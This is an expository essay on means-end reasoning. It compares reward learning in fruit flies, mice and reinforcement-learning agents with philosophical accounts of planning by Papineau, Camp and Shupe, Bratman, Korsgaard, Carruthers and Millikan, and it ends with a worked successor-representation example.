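# Which animals and artificial systems act on ends and means

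## Learning what to pursue and planning how to get it

Means-end reasoning is the ability to have an end in mind, work out what would bring it about, and act on the answer. People do this every day, but many animals and computer programs get what they need without it, by learning from reward which situations are worth seeking. Psychologists, philosophers and researchers in artificial intelligence have tried to find where this kind of learning stops and planning begins. The boundary is hard to find, partly because an animal or program that only learns can behave like one that plans for long stretches.

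A mathematician wants to prove a difficult conjecture. She thinks the proof will probably need tools from a field she barely knows, so she spends the spring reading about it. Nobody has ever rewarded her for reading in that field, and she may find it dull. She reads because she expects it to help with the proof, and she would stop if a colleague showed her that those tools could not work.

Fruit flies also come to pursue things they did not pursue before. *Classical Conditioning of Adult Drosophila* (Okray, Jacob and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard procedure. Experimenters starve about a hundred flies for 16 to 24 hours, put them in a tube lined with plain filter paper, and pass an odour through it for two minutes. After half a minute of clean air, they move the flies to a tube coated with dried sugar and pass a different odour through it for two minutes. They then test the flies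 by giving them two minutes in the dark to spread between the two arms of a T-shaped maze. Each arm carries one of the odours, and neither contains sugar.

The score is the number of flies in the arm with the sugar odour minus the number in the other arm, all divided by the total number of flies. If 75 flies out of 100 go to the sugar odour, the score is (75 − 25)/100, or 0.5. The experimenters then train a second batch of flies with the odours swapped and average the two scores, which cancels any preference the flies already had for one odour. A score of 1 means every fly chose the sugar odour, and 0 means the flies split evenly and showed no sign of memory. Untrained flies split about evenly, so a few minutes of training are enough to make flies walk towards an odour they did not prefer before.

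### Some terms from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI that studies how an agent can learn what to do from reward, and researchers who study animal behaviour have borrowed much of its vocabulary. A *state* is the situation the agent is in, an *action* is something it can do there, and a *reward* is a number it receives afterwards. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions. A policy gives either a single action for each state or, in the more general form in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a probability for each action in that state.

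*Value* differs from reward, though the two words are close in ordinary English. Reward measures how things are going at this moment. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onwards. A fly at the mouth of a tube containing an odour that has been paired with sugar is getting no reward yet, but if sugar usually follows, the value of being there is high. An agent that chose by immediate reward alone would never cross an empty room to reach food, which is why so many of the field's algorithms centre on estimating values well.

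*Principles of Robot Autonomy* lists one further component, an optional model of the environment, which is stored information about what leads to what. An agent can learn accurate values, and act well on them, without a model.

A small example makes this plain. De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, a talk on what reward might correspond to in living creatures, takes a mouse that hears a sound and then finds cheese. After each step the mouse's brain compares what came with what it expected:

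δ = [r + V(s′)] − V(s)

V(s) is the value stored for the state the mouse was just in (hearing the sound), r is the reward that arrives, and V(s′) is the value stored for the next state. The learning rule adds the error, δ, to V(s). At the start, the sound has a value of 0 and the cheese brings a reward of 1, so δ is 1 and the sound's value rises to 1. The next time, δ is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, so the value stays the same, because the mouse got what it expected. (Versions used in practice add only a fraction of δ each time and give less weight to later rewards.) The mouse ends up with a number stored for the sound, which contains no information about the cheese itself.

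Something similar seems to happen in flies. Some of their dopamine neurons signal the rewarding effect of sugar, and this signal changes the fly's preference for whatever odour is present at the time, according to *Presynaptic inhibition of dopamine neurons controls optimistic bias*.

### Target states and success metrics

The word "goal" can attach to two different things in this picture, and on 21 December 2025 a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, writing as paul_dfr, published a short essay to pull them apart: *Two Notions of a Goal*. (The author is probably Paul de Font-Reaulx, the philosopher who gave the talk with the mouse. His curriculum vitae lists a website under nearly the same handle, and the views match.)

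A *target state* is a state of the world that an agent's behaviour is directed at bringing about. A *success metric* is the quantity, such as reward, whose increase drives what the agent learns to pursue. For someone who likes ice cream, eating it is a target state, and the success metric is the value conveyed by the reward signal that eating it triggers. For a reinforcement-learning program, the target states are those its learned policy steers it towards, and the success metric is the output of the reward function its programmers wrote. For the fly, the success metric is the reward from sugar, which has made being at the location of the sugar odour a target state.

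paul_dfr's main claim about how the two are related is that agents acquire their target states by optimizing a success metric. An agent does this at two levels. It learns by revising its estimates of how much of the metric various states will lead to, and it acts by pursuing the states it has come to rate highly. Once programmers stop training a program and release it, it only acts, and its basic target states no longer change, whereas a person or a fly keeps learning while acting.

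Explaining how agents acquire goals requires a success metric separate from the goals themselves, because learning to prefer something requires some standard by which it turned out well. Standard economic theory roughly does without a separate metric, since a person's utility function both records how they rank outcomes and defines what counts as doing well. This is fine for economists who can take preferences as given, but it cannot explain where the preferences came from. De Font-Reaulx describes the difficulty as a regress. Suppose that reward is simply the satisfaction of one's terminal goals. Acquiring a new terminal goal seems to be a case of learning, and learning needs a target to optimize, but the terminal goal was supposed to provide that target.

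Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued for the opposing view in *Reward is not the optimization target*, claiming that trained agents do not, in general, optimize reward. In Turner's view, reward explains only how an agent acquired its dispositions, much as water explains a groove in rock. Turner was still defending this position in a post two days before paul_dfr's.

paul_dfr accepts half of it. Agents seldom learn to pursue reward as such, so reward is rarely a target state. But an agent that keeps learning has to choose, again and again, between a state it already rates highly and one it knows little about that might turn out better. Someone with a favourite ice cream shop walks past a new one. The existing target state cannot settle whether to go in, since the question is partly whether to keep that target state, and settling it takes some common quantity on which the known pleasure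 and the possible discovery can both be measured. paul_dfr also leans on neuroscience, where the dominant view is that brains represent the worth of very different things in a "common currency". That view has its critics, so the argument from exploration has to carry more of the weight.

The disagreement is narrower than it looks. In a September 2023 note, Turner limited the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which raise the probability of rewarded actions directly, without a model of the environment. paul_dfr's argument concerns agents that never stop learning. These include animals, whose motivation is hard to explain without some kind of success metric.

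It is still unclear exactly what the metric is. The 2026 talk treats reward signals as evidence of value rather than as value itself, just as signals from the retina are evidence of distance. One advantage of this view is that it allows reasoning to change how much an agent values something. For example, a person who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, without any new experience of doughnuts. But an agent can have a success metric without reasoning like this, as the mouse does when its number is updated by arithmetic.

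### Ends and means in a plan

Terminal goals, or ends, are the things an agent wants for their own sake. Instrumental goals, or means, are the things it pursues because it represents them as helping to bring about an end. Both are target states, and they differ in their position in a plan. The mathematician's end is the proof, and her means is the reading. We can identify these without knowing why she wants the proof. Teachers may have praised her for proofs when she was ten, but that would be a fact about her success metric and her history, and it wouldn't change the structure of her plan.

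People often conflate the two distinctions by treating reward as the only real end and everything learned from it as a means. The field's terminology contributes to this. Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, describes recent work on which we may represent the "instrumental" expected value of actions alongside the "intrinsic" reward of outcomes. These terms are harmless as names for two quantities in an algorithm. But if we apply them to plans, every action with a learned value counts as instrumental, so the word no longer distinguishes the fly's walk down the maze from the mathematician's reading. And if reward consists of innate signals set off by food, sex and the like, we get the odd result that science and love are merely means of setting off those signals. De Font-Reaulx points out that this is the old objection to psychological hedonism, the doctrine that people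 only ever seek pleasure.

So paul_dfr confines the terminal-instrumental distinction to agents whose policies have a certain hierarchical structure, with some target states serving others. An agent that optimizes a success metric but lacks this hierarchy has neither terminal nor instrumental goals, even if it learns new target states all its life. Its goals are not terminal merely because none of them is a means to anything, since on this view a goal can be an end only within a plan.

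paul_dfr calls the boundary difficult to pinpoint but suggests that it plausibly includes humans and excludes fruit flies, which can learn from reward signals but cannot plan. The claim about humans is safe enough if it covers only some of what people do. paul_dfr cites no experiment for the claim about flies. The odour procedure could not provide that evidence, because flies that merely had a high stored value for an odour would spread through the maze in the same way as flies that expected to find sugar at the end of the arm.

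There is also some slack in the criterion. paul_dfr's planners are "reflective agents", people who take a state as an end and then identify what they need for it, which suggests that they know what they are doing. "Hierarchical structure" is a much weaker demand. An animal's behaviour might well be organised in layers, with some target states depending on others, in a creature that never reflects on anything. The post does not choose between these readings, and the number of species on the human side of the boundary could depend heavily on the choice. (It also admits to some suspicion of the phrase "for their own sake", and de Font-Reaulx has since denied that anything has terminal or instrumental value outright.)

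### What selection favoured and what the animal wants

This distinction is easily confused with one drawn by Richard Ngo, who writes on AI safety. He separates an agent's *design objectives*, meaning whatever its makers or natural selection shaped it to do well at, from the agent's own goals. His example is insects, which contribute to complex, hierarchical societies only because they have inherited the right instincts. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this "competence without comprehension". In 2020, Ngo wrote that the phrase also applied to image classifiers, and probably to AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, two programs that had reached a very high standard at video games. Such systems can be good at their objective without understanding what it is or how their actions serve it.

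An insect society looks much like a plan. An ant carries a seed to the nest, the seed feeds the colony, and the colony raises new queens. This chain of means leading to an end explains why selection preserved the behaviour, but it could be entirely accurate even if no ant had ever represented any link in it. The society has a hierarchy of means and ends, but we cannot tell from the colony's success whether any individual ant has one of its own.

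A design objective also differs from a success metric. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left descendants, but people's brains learn from reward, so people seek out sex and use contraception. There are therefore at least three correct answers to what a fly in the maze is "after": survival and reproduction, which selection favoured; sugar, the reward that drives its learning; and the odour, which its behaviour is directed at in the moment. All three can be correct whether or not the fly approaches the odour *as a means* to sugar.

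The case for saying that the fly acts on ends and means is better than it may sound. The fly seeks out the odour only because sugar once came with it, just as the mathematician reads only because of her proof. In each case, one target state is pursued because of another. But the fly may be responding only to a stored number that sugar raised in the past and that now affects its behaviour without reference to sugar, whereas the mathematician's reading depends on what she currently believes about her proof. If that is the difference, we need a more exact account than "humans can plan and flies cannot" of what must be true of a system for one of its target states to be a means to another. An experimenter should be able to apply that account to a rat, a raven or a computer program.

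## What makes one state a means to another

The philosopher David Papineau opened *The Evolution of Means-End Reasoning* (2001) with an example of planning a haircut one morning. Papineau needed one and would have no other chance for two weeks. The barber down the road would want to talk about philosophy, so Papineau chose the one in Camden Town. The underground would be crowded, but the day was nice and the walk would take only twenty minutes, so Papineau decided to put on some shoes, eat breakfast and walk there.

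Wearing those shoes had no appeal that morning apart from the haircut. The philosophers Elisabeth Camp and Eli Shupe describe what must be true of an agent for one state to depend on another in this way. The agent is in a situation A and has a goal G. It brings about a third state, M, because it represents M as making a difference to whether it gets G. M is not yet actual, and the agent does not value it in itself. G is the end, and M is an instrumental goal. In the haircut case, A is being at home, G is having shorter hair, and M is being in Camden Town. Wearing the shoes is a further means to M.

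### What each clause excludes

Since M is not yet actual, the agent must represent it and keep it distinct from the way things are. A mouse that runs from the smell of a cat does not do this, because the smell itself triggers the running. Camp and Shupe also exclude a hungry bird that flies to its store of nuts, because it acts directly on a need, with no further state in between.

The requirement that M have no value in itself excludes acquired desires. Papineau, in *Human Minds*, gives the example of an animal that regularly passes a landmark on its way to food. The animal comes to want to pass the landmark, and passing it then serves as a reward when the animal learns other things, even if no food follows. This effect, called conditioned reinforcement, wears off if the food is missing for long enough. The animal seeks the landmark because food used to follow it, but passing the landmark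 has become one more thing the animal likes. The fruit flies in the odour maze may have acquired a desire in the same way.

For one state to be a means to another, it must occur because it leads to the other. When an egg strays from a greylag goose's nest, she rolls it back, and if someone takes the egg away just after she has begun, she completes the movement anyway. Her movements normally do return the egg, which matters for a goose, so an observer would naturally call them purposeful. But once she has started, she makes the same movements whether or not they are returning an egg. A golfer also finishes the swing if the ball vanishes halfway through, so the example is evidence about this movement once it has started, and much weaker evidence about geese in general.

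Experimenters often tie food to a string and leave only the near end within an animal's reach. An animal that pulls the food in may represent pulling as what will bring it, or it may see the string as part of the food and simply grab it. In the second case the animal has no M, because it sees itself as already taking hold of G.

Camp and Shupe also want the agent's route from A to G to be justified rather than lucky. At a minimum, the agent must be disposed to act differently if it learns that M no longer leads to G. For example, a person who hears that the Camden barber has closed leaves the shoes by the door. This requirement excludes chains of habit, in which an animal has learned a sequence one stage at a time and each step sets off the next. Such a chain links situations to actions without linking the actions to their outcomes, so the animal will run through it whether or not it currently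 wants the reward at the end. Psychologists can check this by making the reward unattractive.

The definition can be hard to apply. In a troop of about a thousand rhesus monkeys, observers found one that could open coconuts. He carried them to a concrete dock, the hardest and flattest surface on the island, and threw them down with a distinctive toss. Carrying a coconut to a dock looks much like walking to Camden Town, but the observers acknowledged that he might have learned the technique by trial and error, in which case he may take coconuts to the dock only out of habit. It would help to know whether he would still carry them there after watching someone cover the concrete with mattresses.

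### The argument that only people can do it

Descartes held that animals have no reason at all, and pointed out that even people with very little of it invent signs to make themselves understood, while animals do not. Several recent philosophers have also tied means-end reasoning to language. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. An agent uses M as a means only if it grasps that M leads to G. Otherwise it succeeds by luck.
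2. Grasping this takes explicit general information about what leads to what.
3. Applying general information to the case at hand is an inference, and whether an inference is valid depends on the structure of the representations in it.
4. Only language gives thoughts the right kind of structure.
5. Only human beings have language, so only human beings reason from ends to means.

The second step comes from Papineau's 2001 work, which identified means-end reasoning with the use of explicit general information to guide action. The next two steps come from Michael Devitt, who observes that we understand inference as rules operating on structured representations, and that nobody has a theory of how this could work for thoughts not carried by language. José Bermúdez takes a similar view of formal inference, although he thinks that animals can have thoughts without words. Papineau was less committed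 to the fourth step. He found language an attractive explanation of how means-end reasoning evolved, but left open the possibility that our ancestors had played out scenarios in visual imagination.

Camp and Shupe accept the first step and reject the second and fourth. No general law connects shoes with haircuts, and the link between them on one morning depended on the weather, the trains and a talkative barber. Papineau could still act on that link. They argue that it is enough for an agent to grasp that this M would make a difference to this G.

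They still require a weaker kind of generality, in that the agent must represent the connection as holding between things in the world, whatever the agent is doing. A driver who had only ever used a satnav's view of the road ahead, and never a map, could follow instructions to the church and to the pub but could not work out at home how far apart they are. Similarly, a creature that lacked this generality about causes would know what its own actions had brought about, but not how other things affect each other.

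Devitt's remark, in the fourth step, is about the state of theory, so a theory of inference without sentences would answer it. Causal maps provide one. A causal map is a set of points, each standing for an event or a condition, joined by arrows from causes to effects. For example, low air pressure makes a barometer's needle drop and also brings storms, so the map has one arrow from the pressure to the needle and another from the pressure to the storm, but none from the needle to the storm. Someone who sees the needle drop can follow the arrows back to the pressure and on to the storm, and so expect a storm. But if they push the needle down with a finger, its position no longer depends on the pressure, and they learn nothing about the weather. There are exact rules for drawing such conclusions, and they don't require sentences.

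Rats may have causal knowledge that does not come from the results of their own behaviour. Aaron Blaisdell and colleagues reported in 2006 that rats distinguish two effects of a common cause from two links in a causal chain, and that they choose suitable actions after only observing the events.

The rules for reading a causal map can be built into the way an animal works. A defender of the language argument could object that these rules are general information, which the animal would have to state. But Lewis Carroll showed in 1895 that language users can't meet this demand either. If a reasoner has to state every rule that permits a step as an extra premise, it needs another rule to use that premise, and it never reaches the conclusion. Reasoning with sentences therefore also depends on some built-in rules, so needing them is no objection to maps.

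Simulation is another way to reason about means and ends without sentences. An animal might use the machinery it has for seeing and moving to run through an action without moving, and so find out with little effort what would happen. To do this, it has to keep both its goal and its present situation in mind without confusing them. The philosopher Ruth Millikan's account of practical reasoning suits this idea. As Springle summarises it in *Commentary on Ruth Millikan's 'The Origin of Declarative Thought'*, practical reasoning is more like searching for a proof than like a proof. The reasoner starts with a goal and tries, mostly by trial and error, to find a way to reach it. On this account, the finished syllogism, which makes language look indispensable, is only the result of that search.

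### Papineau's attempts to draw the line

Papineau tried hard to defend the human-only view but ended up providing some of the better evidence against it. *The Evolution of Means-End Cognition; Why Animals Cannot Think* (Papineau 2001) claimed that animals use only those means that they or their ancestors have already used to reach an end, whereas people can learn a new means by observation. Papineau's later *Human Minds* considers several versions of this idea and gives an animal counterexample to each.

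The simplest version is that animals cannot put separate facts together. An ape might shake apple trees when it is hungry and throw apples at predators when it is threatened. In a sense, it has the information that shaking produces apples and that apples repel predators. But if a leopard appeared when there were no apples on the ground, the ape would not shake the tree, because its information about shaking is just a disposition triggered by hunger, not by threats.

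Animals overcome this limitation surprisingly easily. A dog that has often heard a bell before being fed will approach the feeding place when the bell rings, although neither the dog nor any of its ancestors ever gained anything by approaching a bell. It has combined "food follows the bell" with "approaching food leads to eating". Papineau therefore adopted the weaker claim that the animal, or its ancestors, must have experienced the behaviour leading to the outcome in at least some circumstances.

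An experiment by the psychologist Anthony Dickinson and colleagues refuted that too. They trained hungry rats in a box where pressing a lever brought dry food pellets and pulling a chain brought sugar solution. Both relieve hunger, but only the solution relieves thirst. When the rats were put back in the box thirsty, they did not at first favour the chain. Once they had drunk the solution while thirsty, even somewhere quite unlike the box, they favoured the chain, although pulling it had never quenched their thirst.

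Dickinson concluded that the rats stored two facts in something like sentences and drew an inference from them. Papineau agrees that the rats drew an inference but thinks dispositions would be enough for it. In training, the rats acquired a desire for the solution and a disposition to pull the chain when they had that desire. When they then drank the solution while thirsty, they acquired a second disposition, for thirst to trigger the desire. A thirsty rat with both dispositions pulls the chain.

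If Papineau is right, the fourth step of the language argument fails even for rats. But this explanation makes the sugar solution something the rats want, much like the landmark on the way to food, so it is a poor example of a means. An animal with an acquired desire for the solution would keep wanting it for a while after it stopped being useful, whereas an agent that wanted it only as a means would lose interest on learning that it no longer quenched thirst. Another difficulty is that Papineau counts even an innate disposition to feed when hungry as representing the fact that feeding behaviour gets food. If "represents M as making a difference to G" requires no more than this, the goose may satisfy it, and whether an animal treats M as a means to G would then depend entirely on whether it adjusts when the facts change.

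The last version of the claim was that animals cannot learn means by watching. Papineau had heard, at third hand, of monkeys on a Puerto Rican research station whose trainers sometimes put coconuts in the camp fire until they burst. The monkeys ate the flesh but seemed unable to learn from this that they could put coconuts in the fire themselves. Even after one monkey somehow learned to do it, the others did not. Ordinary reward learning would explain their failure, since it strengthens whatever the animal itself did before the reward, and the others had only been sitting there.

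Akins and Zentall (1998) trained some Japanese quail to peck at a treadle (a small pedal) and others to step on it, and let untrained quail watch them. The observers copied the action only if they had also seen the performer get food. Dorrance and Zentall (2001) found that the observers also had to be hungry while they watched. Those that were hungry only later, when they were given the treadle, did not copy.

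The quail's behavior shows that humans are not the only animals that learn by observation, but it does not show that quail understand treadles as a means to food. A bird that had learned that pecking brings food should be able to use that fact at its next meal, even if it was full when it learned this. Papineau suggests that seeing another quail eat may reward a hungry onlooker and so strengthen its tendency to mimic. Alternatively, quail that are not hungry may pay no attention to food. Papineau had no further version to offer and presented the paper as the story of a failure.

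### Facts and goals in a single signal

The quail example shows that the definition assumes an agent can use M as a means only if it keeps what it knows separate from what it wants. This separation lets the agent store a fact now and use it later for whatever goal it then has. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, explains how a simpler creature could manage without it.

Millikan starts with the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a grocery list, which can guide what you buy or record what you have bought. If the list and your bag don't match, the mistake is in the bag when the list is a guide and in the list when it is a record. The first use is *directive* and the second is *descriptive*. Desires are directive in this sense, and beliefs are descriptive.

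Some representations both describe and direct. When a hen finds food she calls, and her chicks come running. The call describes because it does its job only if there is food there, and it directs because its job is to bring the chicks to the food. The chicks presumably run without first forming a belief that there is food there, recalling that they want to eat, and concluding that they should go. Millikan named such representations "pushmi-pullyu", after the animal in the Doctor Dolittle books that faces both ways.

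Pushmi-pullyu representations are more primitive than beliefs and desires, and Millikan does not think of them as a belief and a desire combined. An animal can use a bare fact only by combining it with a goal, and a bare goal only by combining it with facts, so an animal that has either must already be capable of some practical inference. This explains why a creature with only pushmi-pullyu representations could not treat one state as a means to another. Knowing that M would bring about G gives an agent no reason to pursue M unless it wants G, whereas the hen's call is a signal to run every time.

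It is harder to say which animals are in this condition. Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that if we add Millikan's claim to the core of teleosemantics, every representation both describes the world and directs action. The label "pushmi-pullyu" would then fail to distinguish the chicks from the mathematician. We can keep part of the distinction by asking whether an animal can use the same piece of information for more than one goal. Millikan's discussion of bees suggests a similar approach. A bee's dance shows other bees where nectar is and directs them to it. Even if the dance leads a bee to mark the place on a mental map, the mark still both describes and directs, assuming the bee only ever uses it to fly there.

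Millikan has also moved away from the idea that only language can separate facts from goals. In *The Origin of Declarative Thought*, she suggests that human thought, rather than human language, may have been the first to represent pure facts about the environment. In *Reply to Alison Springle*, she writes that she is no longer sure of any argument that this kind of thought needs language to come before it or along with it.

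### Sticking to a plan

Some philosophers ask for more than Camp and Shupe do. Michael Bratman is interested in agents who make plans in advance and stick to them. In *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), he describes how an agent who adopts a partial plan settles a practical question about the future. The plan then raises new problems about means and limits the possible solutions. Once Papineau has settled on Camden Town, he has to decide how to get there, and he can dismiss without further thought any suggestion that involves being in Brighton at ten.

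Planning agents are also subject to norms. Their plans should be consistent, they should settle on the means their ends require, and they should not keep changing their minds. Bratman says in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* that the theory is about agents like us, who have limited resources and a serious need for coordination. Habit often keeps the question of whether to reconsider a plan from coming up at all. An agent with unlimited time and computing power, and no need to coordinate with others, could work everything out afresh at every step and would have much less use for such plans.

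*Plans, Planning, and Intention*, a 2026 conference abstract, draws on reinforcement learning to dispute Bratman's claims that forming an intention ends deliberation and comes before planning, and that it switches the agent from thinking about ends to thinking about means. The abstract defines planning as using a model of the environment to simulate the outcomes of future decisions. An agent that plans this way considers whole courses of action, each with its steps and likely result, and picks the one with the best expected outcome. It therefore chooses its end and its means together. Its intention forms along with the planning, if intention needs to be mentioned at all.

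The evidence comes from tasks with several stages, in which a person's first choice affects which options they are likely to face next. People's first choices change with the chances of reaching each set of options and with what those options are worth, as they would if people were simulating what comes next. This supports the claim that people use models. It is weaker evidence that they never settle on an end first, because people have little occasion to commit to an end in a task that lasts only a few choices.

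*Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2026) presses a case that does. Someone has to do an unpleasant job before Friday, and on each day from Monday to Thursday could put it off until the next. Waiting raises the risk that something will get in the way. Psychological studies suggest that people can plan to do such a job early in the week and then do it. The paper considers three explanations that need no lasting intention:

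- The person did not really find the job so unpleasant, as we can tell from the fact that they did it.
- They calculated the growing risk, and adopted a policy for controlling their own choices that gets the job done early.
- They simulated doing the job early and built a successor representation, a stored forecast of which states usually follow from which, that lets them treat the whole sequence as one unit.

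The paper rejects all three explanations and concludes that people store a commitment in memory, which protects them from passing moods. The first explanation does seem too easy, since it rules out temptation by definition. The second is stronger than the paper allows. If Monday is the best day once we count the risk, an agent that simulates the week properly will find that out on Monday and do the job. Bratman's theory has an advantage only if the job looks worse on Monday morning than it did on Sunday night, for no good reason, and the person does it anyway. That happens to most of us, but the weekday example does not necessarily involve it.

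A compromise may be closer to the truth. *Beyond Deliberation* (2026) compares Bratman's theory with the philosopher Sripada's "valuationist" model, in which people consult stored values at each decision and intentions explain little. It proposes that values do motivate us, and that memory keeps revising them while we rest, but that a standing intention also removes options inconsistent with it before we evaluate them. A mechanism based only on value could not do this, because the option it had to exclude might be one we would value highly.

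The answer to the narrower question of what makes M a means would change little if Bratman were wrong here. In the critics' simulations, an agent may go through a state that it cares about only because of what comes afterwards, and M is such a state. If the critics are right, means-end reasoning does not require lasting commitments. If Bratman is right, people also have lasting commitments, which help them stay with a means once they have chosen it.

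### Reflecting on reasons

Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian philosopher, sets a different condition. On her view, an agent reasons about what to do only when it steps back and asks whether its attraction to something is a reason to pursue it. Human beings can do this, she thinks, while other animals act in a world that instinct and perception have already divided into things to eat, things to flee and so on. *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* draws a similar contrast between agents that care only about the outcome and agents that act partly because they are aware of their reasons as reasons.

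People can consider whether their reasons are good ones and most other animals don't, which probably matters a good deal for responsibility. But it is hard to see why M could not be a means for a creature that never does this. Camp and Shupe think it is enough for the animal to respond to the quality of its information, and some animals appear to. Dolphins and rhesus monkeys will switch from a difficult visual test to an easier one with a smaller reward when their performance becomes unreliable. Hurley, in *Making Sense of Animals*, argues that an animal can have reasons of its own without having concepts of them, as long as means and ends can vary separately in its behaviour. For example, it may fail to get something one way and then try another.

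Korsgaard's requirement may also exclude many people. In *Invertebrate Minds*, Carruthers discusses the related view that having a mind requires being subject to norms of rationality. Even a simple norm, such as checking each new belief for consistency with all the old ones, would take a human being unrealistically long to follow. Papineau presumably did not examine the reasons for wanting a haircut before putting on those shoes. A defender of Korsgaard can answer that what counts is the *ability* to reflect, which people have even when they are not using it. That is fair, but it means people make most everyday plans without using the ability that is supposed to make them plans.

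### Beliefs, desires and bees

In *On being Simple Minded*, Peter Carruthers asks for much less than any of these philosophers. He holds that an animal has a mind if it has beliefs and desires that are distinct states, that have parts corresponding to what they are about, and that select its actions by interacting in ways that depend on those parts. This is still a demanding standard. The Australian digger wasp builds an elaborate tower over her burrow, ending in a bell that keeps out parasites. If someone makes a small hole in the neck of the tower, she builds a second tower and bell on top of the hole instead of mending it. An innate sequence of routines, each with its own signal for stopping, would explain everything she does.

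Carruthers thinks honey bees pass this test. Suppose a bee believes there is nectar 200 metres north of the hive. If it wants nectar and believes it is at the hive, it flies 200 metres north. If it wants to be at the hive and believes it is at the nectar, it flies 200 metres south. The same belief contributes to opposite movements, depending on how its parts combine with the bee's other beliefs and desires. Millikan disagrees with Carruthers about what bees do with this information. On her account, a bee only ever flies to the mark on its map, whereas on his it also uses the information to get home and to decide whether to dance. Field experiments on bee navigation bear on which of them is right.

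One objection is that a real thinker should be able to recombine its ideas freely. According to Gareth Evans's Generality Constraint, anyone who can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G can also think that *a* is G and that *b* is F. Bees may not meet this constraint, because they seem to record where nest sites are in relation to the hive, and perhaps never in relation to each other. Carruthers replies that there are many thoughts we could have but never do because they are of no interest, such as that mountains are less easy to eat than rocks. In *Invertebrate Minds* he weakens the constraint to require only that each idea can combine with some others, and he credits both bees and jumping spiders with minds that meet this weaker version.

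Carruthers also denies that an agent must represent causes. A bird flying to its hidden food needs to know where the food is and have a way of flying there, but it does not need to think that flying in a certain direction will cause it to be somewhere. Camp and Shupe left out much the same bird, so their standard is much stricter. The bird and the bee may well act on beliefs and desires. But in both of Carruthers's inferences, a desire and some beliefs about places lead directly to a movement. The bee has a target state and a way of reaching it, and needs no instrumental goal in between.

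In *The Will*, Carruthers agrees with Bratman that human intentions are real states that resist reconsideration, and proposes a mechanism for this resistance. When we notice that a tempting option would interfere with an existing goal, we feel slightly bad, which discourages us from considering the option further. Attention to the goal also suppresses its competitors.

The table summarizes these standards, starting with the least demanding, Carruthers's. The last three are not ranked, because each adds something different to the basic idea of a means.

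| Standard | What the agent needs | Who meets it, according to its supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Carruthers | Separate beliefs and desires that select actions through their contents | People, rats, honey bees, jumping spiders |
| Camp and Shupe | A state M, not valued in itself, that the agent brings about because it represents M as making a difference to G | People and plausibly some rodents, primates and birds of the crow family |
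| The language argument | Explicit general information, with inferences that depend on linguistic structure | People |
| Bratman | Partial plans that settle questions, filter options and resist reconsideration | People, as agents with limited resources |
| Korsgaard | The ability to ask whether one's reasons are good ones | People |

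## Learned value and worked-out value

Experimenters can test whether an agent meets Camp and Shupe's standard, because an agent that uses something as a means should stop using it after learning that it no longer works. But an agent can pass some of these tests without using anything as a means, as the example of a small maze shows.

A maze has two doors at its start. The left door leads to room L, which contains food X, and the right door leads to room R, which contains food Y. Three agents, for whom X is worth 10 and Y is worth 6, explore the maze until they know it well. All three then go left, so watching them get X doesn't reveal how they differ. The first has stored a high number for the left door. The second has stored a forecast of what lies behind each door and, separately, how good each food is. The third has a model of the maze and uses it at the start to work out where each door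 leads.

### How value spreads backwards

The agent with stored numbers learns by the same rule as the mouse that came to value a sound, except that it keeps a value for each action and not just for each state. Q(s, a) is the stored value of taking action a in state s, and after each step the agent corrects it by some fraction α of the error, δ:

δ = r + Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + αδ

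Here a′ is the action the agent takes next. This is called the temporal-difference update because it compares predictions made at successive times. The maze is simple enough that we can count later rewards in full and set α to 1.

All the values start at 0. On the agent's first trip through the left door, entering room L brings no food and the room has no stored value yet, so the door's value stays at 0. Then the agent eats X, and the value of eating in room L rises to 10. On the second trip, entering the room still brings no food, but δ is now 0 + 10 − 0 = 10, so the door's value also rises to 10. Reaching the room has rewarded the agent for choosing the door, which is conditioned reinforcement. In a longer maze, the value would spread back one more step on each trip.

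Repeated often enough, this process produces chains of behaviour. *Social learning through associative processes* gives the example of a gull that approaches a food truck, takes a paper bag and eats the chips inside. A naive gull first goes to the truck because other gulls are there. The bag acquires value because chips follow it, and the bag's value then rewards the gull for approaching the truck. The gull needs only a tendency to approach trucks and a tendency to take bags to produce what an observer sees as an end and two well-chosen means. Neither tendency contains any information about chips.

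Long, efficient sequences of actions are poor evidence of planning, because associative learning can also produce them. *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour* reports that critics often consider such learning too limited to produce tool use or foraging strategies, and analyses when it can optimise sequences of any length. *What can associative learning do for planning?* uses an associative learning model to reproduce the main patterns from two studies of planning in apes and ravens.

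Like the mouse's number for the sound, the door's value doesn't record which reward it is based on. It would be 10 whether room L contained nuts, water or a way out.

### What each agent stores

The three agents are more closely related than they look, and a short derivation in *Reward Bases* helps to show how. Let r be a list of the rewards in every state, and let T be a table of the chances of moving from each state to each other state, given how the agent usually behaves. The value of every state is the reward there, plus the reward one step later, plus the reward two steps later, and so on:

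V = r + Tr + T²r + … = (I + T + T² + …)r = Mr

I stands for the agent's current state. The bracketed expression, M, is the successor representation. For each starting state, it gives how many times the agent can expect to visit every state from then on.

The agent with stored values keeps only V, the product of M and r, and cannot recover either factor from it. The successor agent stores M and r separately and multiplies them when it has to choose. The planner stores T and r and works out the rest when it needs it.

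Peter Dayan, a neuroscientist, showed that values could be split up in this way, and Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, worked out which changes in the world such an agent can cope with. For a choice between doors, the agent needs a forecast for each action:

Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) × R(s′)

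For every state s′, the agent multiplies the number of visits it expects by the reward there, then adds up the results. For the left door, it expects one visit to room L, which has no reward of its own, and one to X, which has a reward of 10, so the total is 10. The same calculation for the right door gives 6.

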